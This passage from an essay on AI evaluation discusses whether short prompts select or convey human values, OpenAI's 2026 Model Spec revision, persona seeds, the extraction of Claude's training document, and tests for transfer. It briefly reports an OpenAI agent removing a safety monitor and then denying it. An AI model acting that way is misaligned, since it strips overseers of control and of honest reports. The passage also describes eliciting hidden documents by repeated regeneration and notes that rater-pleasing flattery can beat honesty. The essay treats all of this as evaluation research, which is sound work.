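The difference between selecting values and conveying them is central to an older dispute about how hard it is to tell an AI what people want. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her out, and it does so through an explosion that throws her body clear. Requiring that she be alive would still allow terrible outcomes,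 and so would adding another condition, because a person's wishes depend on far more values than anyone can list.

Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that language models should change how people see this problem. He said GPT-4 could judge everyday situations about as sensibly as most people, so developers had something close to a usable function that takes an outcome and returns a human-like judgement of it. MIRI's earlier writing had seemed to treat such a function as very hard to obtain. Barnett didn't claim that MIRI had expected AI never to understand people, or that alignment was solved.

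Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting those values into the AI's preferences as well as its predictions. Rob Bensinger had drawn the same distinction in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Much of the dispute is about what MIRI's earlier writing meant, which an evaluator of prompts doesn't have to settle. Developers can consult Barnett's function, which makes it more useful than knowledge that they can't extract from a model, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the function's judgements.

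In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 essay explaining that it was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that fully specifies them. That is a different quantity from the length of a prompt:

- the complexity of the values from scratch includes everything needed to specify them
- their complexity given a particular model includes only what is needed to find them in that model

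If "Do what is best for humanity" reliably selected the right values in some model, selecting them in that model would take at most about six words. Specifying them without the model could still take an enormous amount of information, because the weights would hold the rest of the specification. A short prompt that works is therefore evidence that the values are easy to select in that model, which supports Barnett's point. It isn't evidence that human values are simple.

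The prompt may also select a concept close to the intended one. In training, a model can learn what is good for people, what people call good and what human raters reward. All three would lead to the same answer to most ordinary questions, and nothing in the six-word sentence distinguishes between them. If a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan, though, praise may get a higher rating, while an honest warning would be better for the user. A test needs cases like this, where the concepts lead to different answers.

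A model that has the right concept may still not act on it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Such an agent could probably explain why this was wrong if asked, so an evaluator has to test actions as well as answers about values.

### OpenAI's shorter style guide

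Developers around the world now publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little independent guidance on writing them. One basic choice is how much to spell out and how much to leave to the model's judgement.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to rely more on models' judgement, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what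 people prefer, but keeps some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively.

Removing style rules from the Spec makes sense if models already follow them without being told. In the experiment on unstated requirements, models met omitted format requirements far more often than omitted conditional ones. But a rule's removal isn't evidence that it was redundant. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so habits learned from earlier versions could persist in the weights after the rules are removed. Later models may also learn from those earlier versions, which are public. A proper ablation would train two copies of a model that had never learned the rules, one with them and one without.

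The revision also adds a subsection on using past conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. That could make the model more useful, but it gives the clinic's manager another reason to switch memory off when testing a prompt.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, where several considerations favour the same response, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. These examples are like the standard clauses in the clinic example, because a model that gets them right may have learned nothing from the Spec. An example with two defensible answers would convey more, because a model would need the text to know which one OpenAI wants.

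Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity while deleting style guidance, since loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The company had already distanced itself from principles like Kundu and colleagues'. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own.

OpenAI's evaluations suggest a way to find passages of the Spec that a model interprets correctly without help. OpenAI gives a grading model the Spec and a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance in that test. OpenAI found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec should be enough. If the grades stay the same without the rubric, the grader probably interprets that passage as intended. A third run should leave out both the rubric and the Spec, because the grader might give the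 same grades without either.

### Seeds for a chatbot's persona

Some users believe that a short text can carry a whole persona from one chat to another. In a September 2025 LessWrong post, Adele Lopez described "seeds", short prompts that people were posting, meant to bring out a particular kind of persona in a fresh chat. These personas often wrote about spirals, awakening and consciousness. A user who pastes in a seed and gets a familiar voice may conclude that the seed contained the persona.

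Models can produce much of this without a seed. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that two copies of the model, left to talk freely, usually turned to consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. Those themes are therefore weak evidence that a seed conveyed anything, at least to that model.

Suppose a user has talked for months with a persona called Mira and writes a 40-word seed to recreate her. Before testing it, the user lists ten of Mira's traits. The seed states four of them, including a dislike of metaphors and a habit of ending with a question. The other six, such as warmth and an interest in dreams, aren't in the seed. With memory off, the user tries this seed and one that another person wrote for a different persona, in the same mystical style and of the same length. The invented results, averaged over 20 chats each, are:

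| Traits of Mira | Mira's seed | The other seed |
|---|---|---|
| Four stated in her seed | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Six not stated | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Mira's seed conveyed the traits it stated. The unstated traits appear almost as often with the other seed, so they come from the mystical style or the model's defaults. If the user had only asked whether the new chat felt like Mira, warmth and dreams could have made it seem that the seed conveyed her whole character.

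A seed may imply a trait without stating it. If warmth appeared in 18 of 20 chats with Mira's seed, which doesn't mention it, but in only 2 of 20 with each of several other seeds, that would be evidence that her seed implied it. Removing phrases from the seed could show which ones were responsible.

### A long document behind a short request

The opposite mistake is to dismiss detailed text as invention because the prompt was short. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5 about its system message, and several replies mentioned a section called "soul overview". When Weiss asked for the section's text and regenerated the answer ten times, the text barely changed. Weiss eventually extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values.

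Sceptics had good reason to suspect that the model had invented the text, since models readily produce plausible but fake system messages. In December, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used in training. She added that the extracted versions weren't always accurate but were mostly faithful. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

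The requests named a section and asked for its text, but didn't supply what it should say. The document came from the model's weights, as the Harry Potter novel did. So stable detail can be real without coming from the prompt.

Stability alone wouldn't have proved that the document was real, because greedy decoding returns nearly the same text every time, even if that text is invented. A stronger test is to sample at an ordinary temperature, word the request in several ways and start from different points in the document. If long passages still match, the model probably memorised them. A hidden system message could produce the same result, so the evaluator should also repeat the test without one if the developer offers direct access to the model.

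A model could recite the document's passage about honesty and then mislead a user, or act honestly without being able to recite any of it. The extracted text showed what Anthropic had trained the model on, but finding out how it affected the model's behaviour required separate tests.

### Tests for transfer

Counter-default clauses remain the most useful test when the specification is a set of values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 678 of them to test models trained to follow a 35-article constitution. Each describes a situation and four possible actions. All four are meant to look defensible to someone who hasn't read the constitution, but only one follows it. The model doesn't see the constitution during the test, so a high score has to come from its training.

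The baseline should be the score of a model trained without the constitution, not the 25% expected from guessing. Such a model might score 45%, since the items' writers may have misjudged which answers look defensible. If the model trained with the constitution scores 70%, the constitution accounts for 25 points, not 45. The evaluator could also drop items that models trained without the constitution usually get right, as long as they use different models to choose the items and to calculate the baseline.

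The same test works for a prompt. The evaluator runs the model with the short text, with a null, and with another text of similar length, then compares the scores. If "Do what is best for humanity" scores no higher than the null on these items, it hasn't conveyed the constitution, even if the model's answers are sensible.

A second model family helps to separate the prompt's content from what one model happens to have memorised:

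| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The clause appears in both families only with the prompt | The prompt conveyed it, or selected something both had learned |
| It appears in one family only with the prompt | That model held more of the content, or followed the prompt better |
| It appears in both families with the null prompt | It is a common default |

Most large models learn from much of the same public text, so success in both model families is limited evidence that the short prompt conveyed the specification. Failure in one family can have causes other than the prompt, such as weak instruction-following. Testing that model with the full specification shows whether weak instruction-following is the cause. If the model follows the full text but not the short prompt, it can carry out the instructions, and the short prompt didn't supply enough of them.

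Public specifications make this test harder over time. In November 2025, a request for Claude's character document should have failed with another company's model. Since then, the extracted text and Anthropic's constitution have spread online, so newer models from any company could have learned parts of them. An evaluator can use an older model from another family or change some clauses of the specification. If a changed clause calls for a different action than the published one, a model relying on memory will tend to follow the published clause.

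To test whether the result lasts, the clinic's manager could rerun the 32-word prompt and the frame-only prompt after the model is updated. Suppose the 32-word prompt now produces the locked door in only 12 of 50 drafts, down from 31, while a version that states the rule still produces it in 49. Then the earlier success depended on how the old model completed a hint. If the frame-only count instead rises from one to 30, the rule has become a default and is no longer useful for testing the prompt.

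The hardest test uses cases where two specifications require different actions. It guards against a model that already agrees with the one under test:

transfer = P(action follows A | prompt A) − P(action follows A | prompt B)

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 such cases, and the model follows specification A in 17 of them (85%) when given prompt A and in 16 (80%) when given prompt B. The transfer score is only 5 percentage points, even though the model usually followed A when given prompt A. If it had followed A in just four cases when given prompt B, the score would be 65 points.

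Kundu and colleagues' principle and OpenAI's Model Spec could provide such cases. Suppose a user asks for a letter resigning from a cancer laboratory to take a better-paid job at a gambling company. A model that puts humanity's good first might try to talk the user out of it or refuse to write the letter. Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model can point out what the user may be overlooking, but should then write the letter because the decision belongs to the user. If the model writes the same letter under both texts, the test has not shown that either text controls its response here. The evaluator could then add an explicit instruction to refuse, to see whether any prompt can change that response.
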